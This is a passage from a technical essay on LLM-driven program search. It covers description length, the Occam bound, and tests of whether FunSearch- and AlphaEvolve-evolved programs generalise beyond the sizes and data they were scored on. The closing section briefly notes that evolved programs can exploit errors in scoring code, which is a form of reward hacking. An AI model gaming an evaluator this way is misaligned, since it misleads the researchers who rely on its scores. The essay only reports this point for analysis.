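|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
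| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are at least three ways to describe the outputs for x = 1 to m:

- Store the answers. This takes m bits.
- Use the rule `x%3<1`, which returns 1 for multiples of 3. Its five characters take 40 bits, but it is wrong for x = 5 and some later numbers, so a list of exceptions has to follow. With k exceptions, it takes log₂(m + 1) bits to give their number and log₂(m choose k) bits to give their positions.
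- Use the rule `x%3<1 or x%16==5`, which has no exceptions. Its 16 characters take 128 bits.

| Cases | Stored answers | Short rule with exceptions | Longer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | **16** | 48 | 128 |
| 96 | 96 | **68** | 128 |
| 960 | 960 | 286 | **128** |

Storing the answers gives the shortest description up to about 60 cases, the short rule with exceptions does from there to about 330, and the longer rule does beyond that. With 16 cases, even a correct rule adds more length than it saves. If the exceptions were random measurement errors, a longer rule could not predict them, and the short rule with exceptions would remain the shortest description however many cases were added.

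The three descriptions differ most on numbers beyond m. The stored answers don't cover them, the short rule is right for 23 out of 24 numbers, and the longer rule is always right.

FunSearch doesn't make this trade between length and mistakes, because it considers length only when choosing between programs with equal scores. The Neural Theorizer, described in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026), does. To explain how one observation turns into another, it chains together learned operations and stops at the length k that minimises λ^k times the remaining error, where λ is greater than 1. If λ were 1.1, an extra operation would have to cut the error by more than 9%. Baek and colleagues assume, without proof, that the shortest accurate programs yield the most reusable operations.

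The bit counts in the example depend on Python's notation. Sterkenburg (2023) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that more refined versions of MDL avoid this dependence by measuring the complexity of a whole class of models instead of the length of a single model.

### Regular and accidental information

A two-part description can separate the pattern in some data from the details that follow no pattern. Kolmogorov proposed a way to do this without reference to probability, in the early 1970s according to *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. The model is a finite set S of strings that contains the data x. Describing S takes K(S) bits, and picking x out of S takes log₂|S| more, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. For each budget of α bits, the structure function gives the smallest number of bits left over:

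h(α) = min { log₂|S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ α }

Suppose now that the 40 exceptions to the short rule are in random places among the same 960 outputs. If the description of a set is just long enough to state the number 960, the best set it can describe contains all 960-bit strings, and picking out the right string takes another 960 bits. A description of about 50 bits can specify a much smaller set, the strings that break the short rule in exactly 40 places, and picking out the right one then takes 236 bits. A longer description could also give the positions of some exceptions, but each extra bit would save only about one of those 236 bits. The first 50 bits or so are therefore the regular information in the data, and the other 236 are accidental.

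If the exceptions follow the longer rule instead, the function falls to zero at a budget of about 128 bits, and all the information is regular. For 960 coin tosses, almost all the information is accidental.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that the set with the fewest bits left over is always a model of best fit for its budget, even if the process that produced the data isn't among the models considered. This result is about the data at hand and doesn't guarantee a good fit to later data. It also can't be used directly, because no program can compute K.

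The length of a program is an incomplete guide to generalisation because it includes both general rules and stored exceptions. A 286-bit program might consist of a 50-bit rule and 236 bits of stored exceptions, and only the rule would help on new cases. An evolved heuristic with many finely tuned constants may also mix the two.

### The Occam bound

The number of short programs is small, so a short program is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Suppose a program is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases. The chance that it gets m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits, so the chance that any of the bad ones fits all the examples is less than

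2^ℓ × e^(−εm)

If we set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε, we get

ε = (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every program of ℓ bits that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε. For δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Program length in bits | Limit on the error rate with 1,000 examples | Examples needed for a limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.04 | 380 |
| 500 | 0.35 | 3,500 |
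| 1,760 | 1.22 | 12,200 |
| 4,000 | 2.78 | 27,800 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the last two rows give no guarantee for 1,000 examples. Some of FunSearch's published functions are about as long as the programs in these rows, measured in the symbol code for the second-to-last row and as plain text for the last. Programs of that size can work perfectly on new cases, but with 1,000 examples, their length gives no reason to expect it.

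The bound is never useful for a program that stores its answers. Storing arbitrary answers takes at least one bit per example, so ℓ is at least m and the limit on the error rate is at least ln 2, or 0.69, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing randomly between two answers. In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) discusses a textbook algorithm called Memorize, which stores every example and answers 0 to everything else. If the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, its error rate approaches zero as examples accumulate, but nobody can tell in advance how many it will need.

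The same formula can cover all lengths at once. If no program is the beginning of another, we can allow each program of ℓ bits a failure probability of 2^(−ℓ) × δ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. For programs that get some examples wrong, a similar argument limits how much worse they do on new cases than on the examples:

√((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

For 500 bits and 1,000 examples, that is 0.42, so a program that is wrong on 2% of the examples could still be wrong on 44% of new cases.

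### What the bound requires

We must fix the code that defines program length before looking at the data. Otherwise we could add a built-in function `f` to Python that contains all 1,000 answers. The program `f` would take eight bits, and the formula would give an error bound below 1%, even though the program only stores the answers. Sterkenburg discusses a similar objection, in which someone picks a hypothesis that fits the data perfectly and then declares it the only member of its class, and replies that the objection misunderstands the guarantee. The derivation assumes that the list of programs is fixed before the examples are drawn at random.

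For the same reason, a code based on a language model's probabilities qualifies only if the user fixes the model and the prompt before drawing the examples. FunSearch's prompts contain programs selected for their earlier scores, so the probabilities at the end of a run depend on the data.

The examples also have to be independent draws, and new cases have to come from the same distribution. A heuristic evolved on small parcels is not guaranteed to work on large ones. Sterkenburg notes that researchers disagree about how often the assumption of independent draws is realistic, and that a change of distribution can make even a well-tested rule fail.

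The 95% in the calculation refers to the draw of the examples. Before the draw, there is at most a 5% chance of getting examples that some bad short program happens to fit. This does not mean that the program we find has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how common good programs are.

A user who can draw fresh examples can bound a program's error rate without considering its length. If a finished program gets 1,000 fresh examples right, the same calculation with a single program in place of 2^ℓ limits its error rate to ln(20)/1,000, or 0.3%. Sterkenburg mentions that practitioners normally make this kind of check on a separate test set. Length matters for the guarantee only when the same examples are used to select the program and to evaluate it.

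### One object or six sizes

The bound is uninformative for a single cap set. The set counts as one example, and for m = 1 and δ = 0.05 the limit is above 1 for a program of any length. The 6,561 calls to the priority function in eight dimensions together produce that one set. They aren't independent examples with right and wrong answers, and the set's score doesn't show how well the function would work in nine dimensions.

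Testing a program on n = 3 to 8 gives only six examples. Even if they were drawn at random, the limit would be above 1 for any program of five bits or more. They aren't drawn at random, and the cases of interest, n = 9 and up, are outside the tested range.

A very short program can get six examples right and fail on the next one. For example, the Python expression `n%2` returns 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. As a test for prime numbers, it is correct for 3 through 8 and fails at 9, which is odd but not prime.

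Drawing the sizes at random would help only within a fixed range. If we drew 1,000 sizes between 3 and a million, the bound could limit the share of sizes in that range on which a program fails. It couldn't show that the program works for every size in the range, let alone for all n, which would need a proof. We also can't sample neutrally from all sizes, because no distribution gives every whole number the same probability. AlphaEvolve's results across sizes are therefore a different kind of evidence from a statistical guarantee.

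### Learning programs from 200 examples

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested whether a language model can find short rules from a small sample. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the examples. Going through every program in order of length would be hopeless, since there are about 10^21 strings of just ten characters. The researchers replaced this search with a method called LLM-PV, for "propose and verify":

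1. Draw 200 labelled examples and put 100 of them in a prompt.
2. Ask a language model for up to five Python programs that fit them.
3. Run the programs on the other 100 examples and keep the one with the fewest errors.

They then tested the chosen program on 10,000 new inputs. Each of the 13 tasks had two equally common answers, so guessing would be right half the time. In one task, the answer depended on whether the number of 1s in ten unknown positions of a 100-bit string was odd. Others involved recognising palindromes, correctly nested brackets or 100-digit prime numbers. For comparison, the researchers trained neural networks with one to two billion parameters on the same 200 examples by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error. They trained some networks from scratch and fine-tuned others already trained on text and code.

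| Task | LLM-PV, GPT-5-Thinking with tools | LLM-PV, GPT-5-Thinking without tools | Best network trained from scratch | Best fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-position parity | 100% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| Palindromes | 100% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| Nested brackets | 100% | 80% | 52% | 53% |
| Primes | 100% | 53% | 59% | 59% |
| Whether x + 47 is prime | 81% | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |

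With tools that let it run code and test its ideas before proposing a program, the language model reached 100% on ten of the 13 tasks. Without tools, it reached 100% on only one. The open models in the study, which also had no tools, mostly stayed near 50%. The result therefore depended heavily on the model's own search as well as on the preferences it had learned from text.

Even with more data, a network with 75 million parameters got only about 51% of new cases right on ten-position parity and 60% on primes, though it had learned all 100,000 training examples for each task. The Occam bound would have guaranteed 99.5% accuracy for a compact parity program that fit the same number of examples. The network had no such guarantee, even though a short program for the task existed, because the bound covers only short programs that fit the data.

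Singhal and colleagues also prove that a simplified form of gradient descent, which receives b bits about each example, needs at least on the order of √N / 2^b examples to learn parity. Here N is the number of possible sets of positions. For ten positions out of 100, N is about 1.7 × 10^13, so √N is about four million. But with b = 16, the bound is only about 64 examples, ignoring the unknown constant, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why networks failed with 100,000.

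Program length doesn't explain why LLM-PV succeeded either. The team's figures imply a parity program of roughly 100 characters, for which the Occam bound is far above 1 with only 100 or 200 examples. The guarantee comes from the second half of the sample, which the model didn't have when it wrote the programs. Choosing among five finished programs is like choosing among programs of log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits. If the winner gets all 100 of those examples right, its error rate is at most

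(ln 5 + ln 20) / 100 = 0.046

with 95% confidence, whatever its length. LLM-PV never compares the lengths of programs.

Another test went beyond the conditions of the bound: the researchers drew 200 examples of length 10 and tested the resulting networks and programs on inputs of up to length 100. The networks' accuracy fell to about 50%. LLM-PV stayed accurate, and for pattern matching and a three-position parity task it produced programs that worked at every length tested. Those programs succeeded on a new distribution because their rules didn't depend on input length, as the fourth link in the FunSearch argument requires.

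The tasks favoured the method, however, because most have short algorithms that a language model could know from its training. In one logged run on primes, the model began with last digits and digit sums and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method. The hash task also has a short program, since Python's standard library includes SHA-256, but the examples gave no usable hint of it. LLM-PV came first on only one of five ordinary data sets, which included income and diabetes records. Such data may have no short exact rule, in which case the method loses its advantage.

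### Is simplicity a reason to expect accuracy?

In 1999, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated two versions of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The first is to prefer the simpler of two models that do equally well on new cases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives interpretability and computational efficiency as possible reasons to do so. The second is to prefer the simpler of two models that fit the examples equally well, because the simpler one should be more accurate on new cases. Domingos accepted the first version but rejected the second as a general principle.

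His theoretical objection is that the proof of the Occam bound depends on the number of programs, not on their simplicity. We could pick 2^500 programs at random, each a million characters long, before seeing any data. If one of them then fitted 1,000 examples, the bound would limit its error rate to 0.35, the same as for a 500-bit program. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, and Sterkenburg also cites a later "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses small classes of complex hypotheses and gets a similar guarantee.

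A 500-bit code can number those long programs, which makes them short in that code, so the formula still applies to them. But the objection stands, because the guarantee comes from choosing a small list of candidates in advance, and the programs that are short in Python are only one such list. Preferring that list requires a further reason, such as experience that Python's operations suit the problem.

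Sterkenburg accepts that the theory doesn't justify a preference for simple individual hypotheses, but defends a preference for simple classes. He measures a class's simplicity by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a hypothesis for every possible combination of answers. A class with a low VC dimension can fit few patterns, so a good fit is less likely to be luck. The VC dimension doesn't depend on how the hypotheses are written.

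Domingos objected that the VC dimension can conflict with ordinary ideas of simplicity. The curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a suitable α can separate any number of points in any way. Sterkenburg answers that a family which can fit almost anything is complex in a legitimate sense. Counting bits leads to the same conclusion, because there are 2^m ways to label m points, so some of them require a value of α that takes about m bits to write.

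Sterkenburg's defence doesn't address whether the truth is simple. A small class gives a stronger guarantee of finding its best member, but even that member may be poor. Sterkenburg later extended the argument to methods that add a penalty for complexity to the error on the examples. Dividing the candidates into a simple and a complex group gives a better guarantee if the best candidate is simple and a worse one if it isn't. The theory doesn't determine which case applies, so the choice has to be based on knowledge of the problem.

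Practical evidence also counts against the stronger version of the razor. Webb's *Occam's razor in machine learning* describes a procedure called grafting, which adds branches to a finished decision tree (a chain of questions that ends in a prediction). The trees become more complex, and their errors on new cases fall. This refutes the claim that a simpler tree is always more accurate, but is compatible with the bound, which sets an upper limit on error and doesn't rank the programs below that limit.

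In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos proposes an alternative, which is to estimate a hypothesis's error from the search steps that led to it. The same hypothesis can then have different expected errors depending on how the search found it. He reports that two versions of this method significantly improved a rule-learning program. The idea suits program search, where the number of candidates is often known. If someone wrote a million programs in advance and one of them fitted 1,000 examples, its error rate would be at most (ln 1,000,000 + ln 20)/1,000, or 1.7%, with 95% confidence, even if the program took 4,000 bits. A FunSearch run also tests about a million programs, but it writes later ones in response to earlier scores, so this calculation doesn't cover it and a fresh test set is the safer check.

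### MDL in symbolic regression

Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits numerical data. It resembles program search, but the formulas can be short enough to list. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) introduced a method that tries every formula up to a chosen complexity and ranks them by MDL, with accuracy and complexity both measured in units of information. Earlier algorithms sampled formulas and had an unknown chance of missing a good one. They also needed rules for trading accuracy against complexity. In a 2025 review of the exhaustive method, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, Desmond considers these rules ambiguous and poorly justified in most cases.

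This makes it a cleaner test of MDL than a FunSearch run, because the ranking doesn't depend on which formulas a language model writes. Desmond applied it to the expansion history of the universe, the behaviour of gravity in galaxies and the potential of the inflaton, a hypothetical field that many cosmologists think drove a rapid expansion of the early universe. In all three cases, it found many formulas that gave existing observations a shorter description length than the standard formulas in the literature did. This comparison doesn't test whether the new formulas also predict new observations better.

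## Tests on sizes and data the search did not see

Researchers have directly tested whether evolved programs generalise by running them on cases that didn't affect their scores, including larger versions of the same problem and data from other sources. Some evolved programs work at every size, while others with equally good scores failed just beyond the sizes used in the search.

### One program for many sizes

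In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that takes the problem size as input, and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. A program that stores its answers needs a separate table for each size, so it gets longer as sizes are added, while a general rule stays the same length. Even without a penalty for length, a language model can write only a limited amount of code, so a program that scores well on many large sizes has to compute most of its answers.

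Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for Kakeya sets. For a prime p, take the p³ points (x, y, z) whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and do all arithmetic modulo p. A Kakeya set is a collection of these points that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17, AlphaEvolve found a set of

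p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. That is 53 of the 125 points for p = 5, and 266,501 of about 1.03 million for p = 101. A table with one bit per point would take 125 bits for p = 5 and over a million for p = 101, but the same short rule covers both. Let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The main part of the set consists of all points for which both of these numbers are in S:

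x² + y + z + g

x² + y − z + g

About half of all numbers are squares modulo p, so about a quarter of the points meet both conditions. These points contain many lines. On a line of points (t, at + c, bt + d), the two numbers become t² + (a + b)t + (c + d + g) and t² + (a − b)t + (c − d + g). For any a and b, we can choose c and d so that both are perfect squares for every t, the first being (t + (a + b)/2)², which puts the whole line in the set. Some extra points with x = 0 provide the remaining directions.

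Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, derived the formula for the size and proved it. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, then turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The formula therefore holds for every prime of this kind, including those that AlphaEvolve never used. The improvement was small, since the first two terms match the best earlier construction. AlphaEvolve also found constructions in four and five dimensions, but the mathematicians had to check those proofs by hand. The four-dimensional construction closely resembles one in a published paper. The researchers hadn't explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper, though its language model could have learned the idea from its training data.

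A related problem concerns Nikodym sets, where every point must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built a promising set from complicated surfaces of high degree, which Deep Think had difficulty analysing. The mathematicians replaced these by hand with surfaces of lower degree and added probabilistic arguments. This gave a simpler construction that the search had not found, and it improved on both AlphaEvolve's and the best known one.

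The prompt also affected the results. For two-dimensional Nikodym sets over fields with q = p² elements, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q log q of the q² points. Georgiev and colleagues then added to the prompt that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2), and AlphaEvolve eventually found several constructions that did so. For p = 101, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million. In another experiment, they gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's construction. It did, and it slightly improved the score with small tricks that happen to work for small primes. Tricks that don't generalise can therefore raise a score even when it is averaged over many sizes.

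### Showing only the small solutions

Georgiev and colleagues report that programs generalised better when AlphaEvolve had access to less data. When they wanted an interpretable program that worked for many sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve the previous best solutions only for small n. They call this "less is more" and suggest that limiting the data encourages more fundamental ideas. Showing fewer solutions may help because AlphaEvolve has less to copy, while its programs are still scored on many sizes.

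They cite three problems as examples:

- **Block stacking.** The task is to stack n identical blocks so that they reach as far as possible over the edge of a table. The greatest overhang is half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n block widths. The prompt contained a scoring function that didn't mention blocks, and AlphaEvolve produced a correct general solution after one or two iterations.
- **Tiling.** The task is to place rectangles on an n × n grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few rectangles as possible. AlphaEvolve could see its constructions for several small n. It found the optimum of n + 2√n − 3 rectangles when n is a perfect square, which is 2,112 for n = 2,025, compared with 4,048 for an easy construction.
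- **Kakeya and Nikodym sets.** The evaluator scored each construction on many large primes or prime powers.

The descriptions of these problems don't include a control run that differed only in also showing solutions for larger n. The paper's ablations vary the number of parallel threads and the language model. The finding is therefore an observation by experienced users, and the size of the effect is unknown.

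Block stacking is also weak evidence that the search discovered a pattern, because the solution is well known and the language model may have recognised it. A familiar rule can be much easier to find than an unfamiliar one of similar length. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* notes that FunSearch often writes a correct test for prime numbers in the first generation, but has much more trouble testing whether a number is five less than a prime. The code for block stacking did become shorter, from 19 lines in the first correct program that Georgiev and colleagues print to 11 in the replacement that AlphaEvolve wrote to make the code more readable.

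The tiling result shows that a successful generalisation can be narrow. The prompt specified a construction that worked for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. One resulting program was optimal for perfect squares but inconsistent for other values of n. Some programs generated the right tiling directly, while others happened to work without any identifiable principle.

### Hypercubes of permutations

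*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes a case in which a program appeared to work for every n and mathematicians then worked out why. The problem is how large a hypercube is contained in a network whose points are the n! orderings of n objects. Two points are joined if swapping two objects turns one ordering into the other. For n = 4, the 24 orderings include the 16 corners of a four-dimensional hypercube.

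The full account is in Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*. They scored programs by the d-invariant, a related quantity that equals the dimension for the hypercubes they found. Their best construction before the search gave 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

The researchers began with FunSearch. An early run used only n = 11 and found a short program with a d-invariant of 17, which is 2n − 5. The same program scored only 13 for n = 13, but a new run that started from it soon reached 21, again 2n − 5. The key change replaced `n//3` with `n//4` as the start of a range. (In Python, `//` divides and rounds down.) Each expression equals 3 at the n used in its run. When the researchers replaced the expression with a plain 3, the program gave 2n − 5 for every n they tried.

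A preference for short code would have helped here, because `3` is three characters shorter than `n//3`. But the program has roughly 300 characters, so FunSearch's original sampling rule would favour the shorter version by only about 1%. Scoring on both 11 and 13 would have favoured the general version immediately, because a score on one size can't separate the two.

Ellenberg and colleagues say that programs evolved by FunSearch on one size, or a fixed set of sizes, usually don't generalise well. In their example, a program that places points on a 9 × 9 grid without forming an isosceles triangle does poorly on larger grids. They cite *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, whose summary says more positively that in some contexts FunSearch learns principles that generalise. They also report that scoring FunSearch programs on many sizes at once has given weak results in many experiments.

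They then switched to AlphaEvolve and averaged the scores for all n from 10 to 50. The prompt asked for a general construction instead of a search. After several hours, the best programs still scored about 2n, but after a night the run had found something much better. When n is a power of 2, the new construction gives a hypercube of dimension (n/2) log₂ n:

| n | Earlier construction | New construction |
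|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

One corner of the hypercube is the list of numbers from 0 to n − 1 with their binary digits reversed. For n = 8, the number 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. The full list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the opposite corner is the same list backwards. Ellenberg and colleagues proved that this construction works for every power of 2, and that no hypercube can have more than about twice the dimension of this one. They had already found the same two orderings for n = 8, but didn't notice the binary pattern until they had a program that also produced it for larger n.

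The pattern is short, but Ellenberg and colleagues call the program that led to it "rather long" and say it contains much more useless code than their FunSearch programs. It includes a general search routine that they believe almost never runs, and it tries a large class of recursive constructions but always ends up using the same one. Unlike the AlphaEvolve prompt, the FunSearch prompt had asked for short code. The mathematicians took several days to work out what the program was doing. Williamson describes the search as one for objects of low Kolmogorov complexity. The hypercube fits that description, but the length of this program would be a poor estimate of the hypercube's complexity.

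The search had also discarded simpler programs that produced the right orderings for powers of 2. These did very badly on other sizes, and only two of the 41 sizes in the score, 16 and 32, are powers of 2. If such a program scored zero on all other sizes, its total would be 32 + 80 = 112. The researchers later suggested a score that would give each n the best result for any size up to n, since a hypercube for a smaller size can also be used for a larger one. The same program's total would then be 2,104. The final program had to perform adequately on all 41 sizes, which may help explain its length.

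### Deletion-correcting codes

Weindel and Heckel used FunSearch to construct deletion-correcting codes, a problem where many programs reach a perfect score, so their results show how differently such programs can behave on larger sizes. A deletion-correcting code is a set of n-bit sequences that a receiver can still tell apart if one bit goes missing. For n = 4, one such code is 0000, 0110, 1001 and 1111. Deleting a bit from 1001 leaves 001, 101 or 100, and deleting a bit from any of the other three sequences produces none of these. The aim is to include as many sequences as possible.

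*LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (Weindel and Heckel, 2025) searches for priority functions that a greedy algorithm uses to build codes. The algorithm repeatedly adds the sequence with the highest priority, taking the first in dictionary order if there is a tie, and removes every sequence that conflicts with it. The evaluator ran each function on sequence lengths n = 6 to 11, for which the largest possible codes are known, and scored it by the size of its code at n = 11. Weindel and Heckel then tested the best functions up to n = 16, and some up to n = 25, and compared the results with the Varshamov–Tenengolts codes, a 1965 construction that mathematicians believe to be optimal.

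| Source of the code | n = 11 | n = 13 | n = 14 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting function, equal priorities | 125 | 406 | 737 | 2,468 |
| First optimal function in one run | 172 | 449 | 794 | 2,515 |
| Best results of the standard runs | 172 | 586 | 1,054 | 3,389 |
| Functions from prompts about sequences | 172 | 586 | 1,096 | 3,856 |

The third row combines results from several functions. The second and fourth rows show functions with perfect scores for all lengths from 6 to 11, so those six lengths were not enough to distinguish them. For n = 16, one of them barely improves on the starting function, while the best ones match the Varshamov–Tenengolts code.

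The prompt made more difference. The standard prompt let the function use the graph of conflicts between sequences. Of the two prompts that led to the best functions, one removed the graph and the other told the model to consider the structure of the sequences. With the second prompt, the language model StarCoder2 wrote a function that gives the Varshamov–Tenengolts code for every length n. The function adds up the positions of the 1s, counted from the right, divides by n + 1 and rounds down. For n = 4, the sequence 1111 has a sum of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 and a priority of 2, so the skeleton adds it first. Of the sequences with priority 1, it adds only 0110 and 1001, because the others conflict with sequences already in the code. It then adds 0000. The function also contains a condition that is never true and a remainder operation that never changes the result, so even a program that works for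 every length can include useless code.

One function that Weindel and Heckel had evolved for single deletions also produced a code for two deletions with 50 sequences at n = 13, beating the previous record of 49. Searches that scored codes for two deletions raised the record from 32 to 34 for n = 12 and from 201 to 204 for n = 16. The n = 16 record came from a search that used only lengths up to 12. But the researchers found no function that was optimal for one deletion and also matched the records for two deletions at every length tested.

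Weindel and Heckel's prompt asked for short code, and their sampling rule favoured short functions. They justify the rule by Kolmogorov complexity, which concerns program length, but the advantage they name is that short functions often run faster. They attribute generalisation to searching over functions instead of sequences. Any function that takes n as an input can run on a new length, whether or not it is short, but a list of sequences can't.

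### Bin packing

FunSearch's bin packing heuristics worked on much larger instances than those used to evolve them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one on random instances the size of those in OR1, a standard benchmark with 120 items per instance. They compared it with best fit, a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a lower bound on the number required:

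| Benchmark | Items | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 4.94% | 2.47% |

FunSearch's advantage grew with the number of items. However, all four benchmarks use bins of capacity 150 and draw item sizes from the same range, 20 to 100, so they don't test a heuristic on different kinds of items.

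A heuristic can depend on those sizes. The 11-branch function that FunSearch found for these benchmarks compares the space left in a bin with fixed thresholds. If we recorded the same problem in millimetres instead of centimetres, every space would be ten times as large, and the function could pack the items differently, while best fit would pack them the same way.

In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), Sim, Renau and Hart tested heuristics evolved with language models on a much broader collection of bin packing benchmarks. Most of the evolved heuristics didn't generalise well, while existing simple heuristics did. They also evolved new instances on which each heuristic beat the others, to map where it worked. They concluded that users should weigh the benefit of a heuristic that works only on a small range of instances against the considerable resources needed to evolve it.

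Herrmann and Pallez (2025) studied the evolved heuristics in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. They found that people could read the code, but that even experts in the field struggled to understand how it worked. Their own algorithms for the same kinds of instances were simpler, performed better and generalised more widely, which suggests that the instances were fairly easy. They also argue that the claim of a new discovery wrongly assumed that researchers had already studied these instances. Beating best fit on them is therefore a weaker achievement than it seems.

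These results count against a simple version of the FunSearch argument. The heuristics were short and worked on larger instances of the same kind, but they were hard to understand and often failed on other kinds of instance. The better algorithms were even simpler, and people found them by analysing the problem.

### Detecting false claims

*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of program length with performance on new data. An uncertainty quantification method estimates how unsure a language model is about a statement, which can help detect false claims. The researchers evolved such methods as Python programs. Each program took internal data from Llama-3.1-8B, mainly the probability the model gave each token of a claim, and returned one number.

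The evaluator scored programs on the training part of PopQA, a set of factual claims labelled true or false. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a program gives a random false claim a higher uncertainty than a random true one, so guessing scores 50%. Most runs had 500 rounds, each producing two new programs, and started from Sequence Probability, a simple method based on the probability of the whole claim. Seleznyov and colleagues ran the search 20 times with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and ten times with Anthropic's Claude models. They then tested selected programs on new PopQA claims and eight other data sets.

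The best evolved methods did significantly better than Sequence Probability on six of the nine data sets and equally well on one. The average improvement reached 6.7%. This figure is somewhat favourable because the researchers shortlisted 30 Claude methods by their results on PopQA and then chose the best of them by their test results.

The prompt favoured simplicity through the instruction "Use up to 3 features", where a feature is a quantity calculated from the internal data. The gpt-oss programs stayed within this limit, and one of the best simply gave more weight to the probabilities of later tokens. The Claude programs exceeded it, typically using 10 to 30 features, but they generalised better. The most accurate one added up 36 features with different weights.

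Seleznyov and colleagues find this surprising, because classical statistics predicts that a method with many features will overfit, that is, fit accidental details of its training data. They conjecture that the language model's prior knowledge and the evolutionary selection of whole programs limit overfitting. The result is consistent with the Occam bound, which limits the errors of short programs but doesn't imply that long ones fail. It doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because the simple and complex programs came from different language models.

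Seleznyov and colleagues took the features from two Claude programs and fitted new weights by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The fitted weights had almost no positive correlation with the evolved ones but gave similar results. They say that the evolved weights generalised slightly better to the other data sets, but averaged over those eight data sets, the evolved weights were ahead by about 0.75 percentage points for one program and behind by about the same amount for the other.

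They then measured complexity by counting lines of code and, for each run, calculated the correlation between a program's line count and its accuracy on new PopQA claims. Longer programs were consistently more accurate only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b showed no consistent positive relationship. Other measures, such as the number of operators, followed the same pattern.

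This is evidence against a general rule that shorter programs do better on new cases. However, the new claims came from the same data set that the search used, so the correlations don't show whether longer programs do better or worse on the other eight data sets. The extra length also may not cause the higher accuracy. The search starts with a simple method and tends to improve over time, so if programs also grow, later ones will be both longer and more accurate even if the extra lines contribute little.

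The evolved methods transferred less well to a new task than to a new data set. The new task was selective prediction, in which a method ranks a model's answers by uncertainty so that a user can reject the worst ones. The answers included summaries and translations, which can be partly right. Many of the methods evolved on true-or-false claims did worse than established methods, including Sequence Probability. New searches on two data sets for this task produced methods that roughly matched the established ones.

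Of these researchers, only Seleznyov and colleagues systematically compared program length with performance on new cases. Weindel and Heckel favoured short functions but didn't compare the lengths of those that generalised with those that didn't. Ellenberg and colleagues describe the length of their program only in words. Georgiev and colleagues, and the FunSearch team in its bin packing tests, report how well programs performed on problems of different sizes, but not how performance varied with program length.

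## Long programs, stored answers and exploited scorers

An evaluator that checks only a program's output gives the same score to a ten-line program and a thousand-line one if they print the same object. It scores a program that computes the object no higher than one that stores it, and it cannot distinguish a real solution from one that exploits an error in the scoring code. Preferring short programs helps with only some of these problems and can make others worse.

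### Why programs grow

Researchers in genetic programming, the older field that evolves programs through random changes, use the term "bloat" for useless program growth. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) cites a definition of bloat as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness", where fitness means the score. Longer programs are harder to read, can take more time to run, and can make the random changes less effective.

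One explanation is that useless code protects useful code. Suppose each random change damages one line of a program. If the program has ten lines and all of them matter, every change harms it. If we add 30 lines that never affect the output, three out of four changes hit one of those lines and do no harm. The padded program's descendants therefore keep their score more often than the short program's do, and they inherit the padding.

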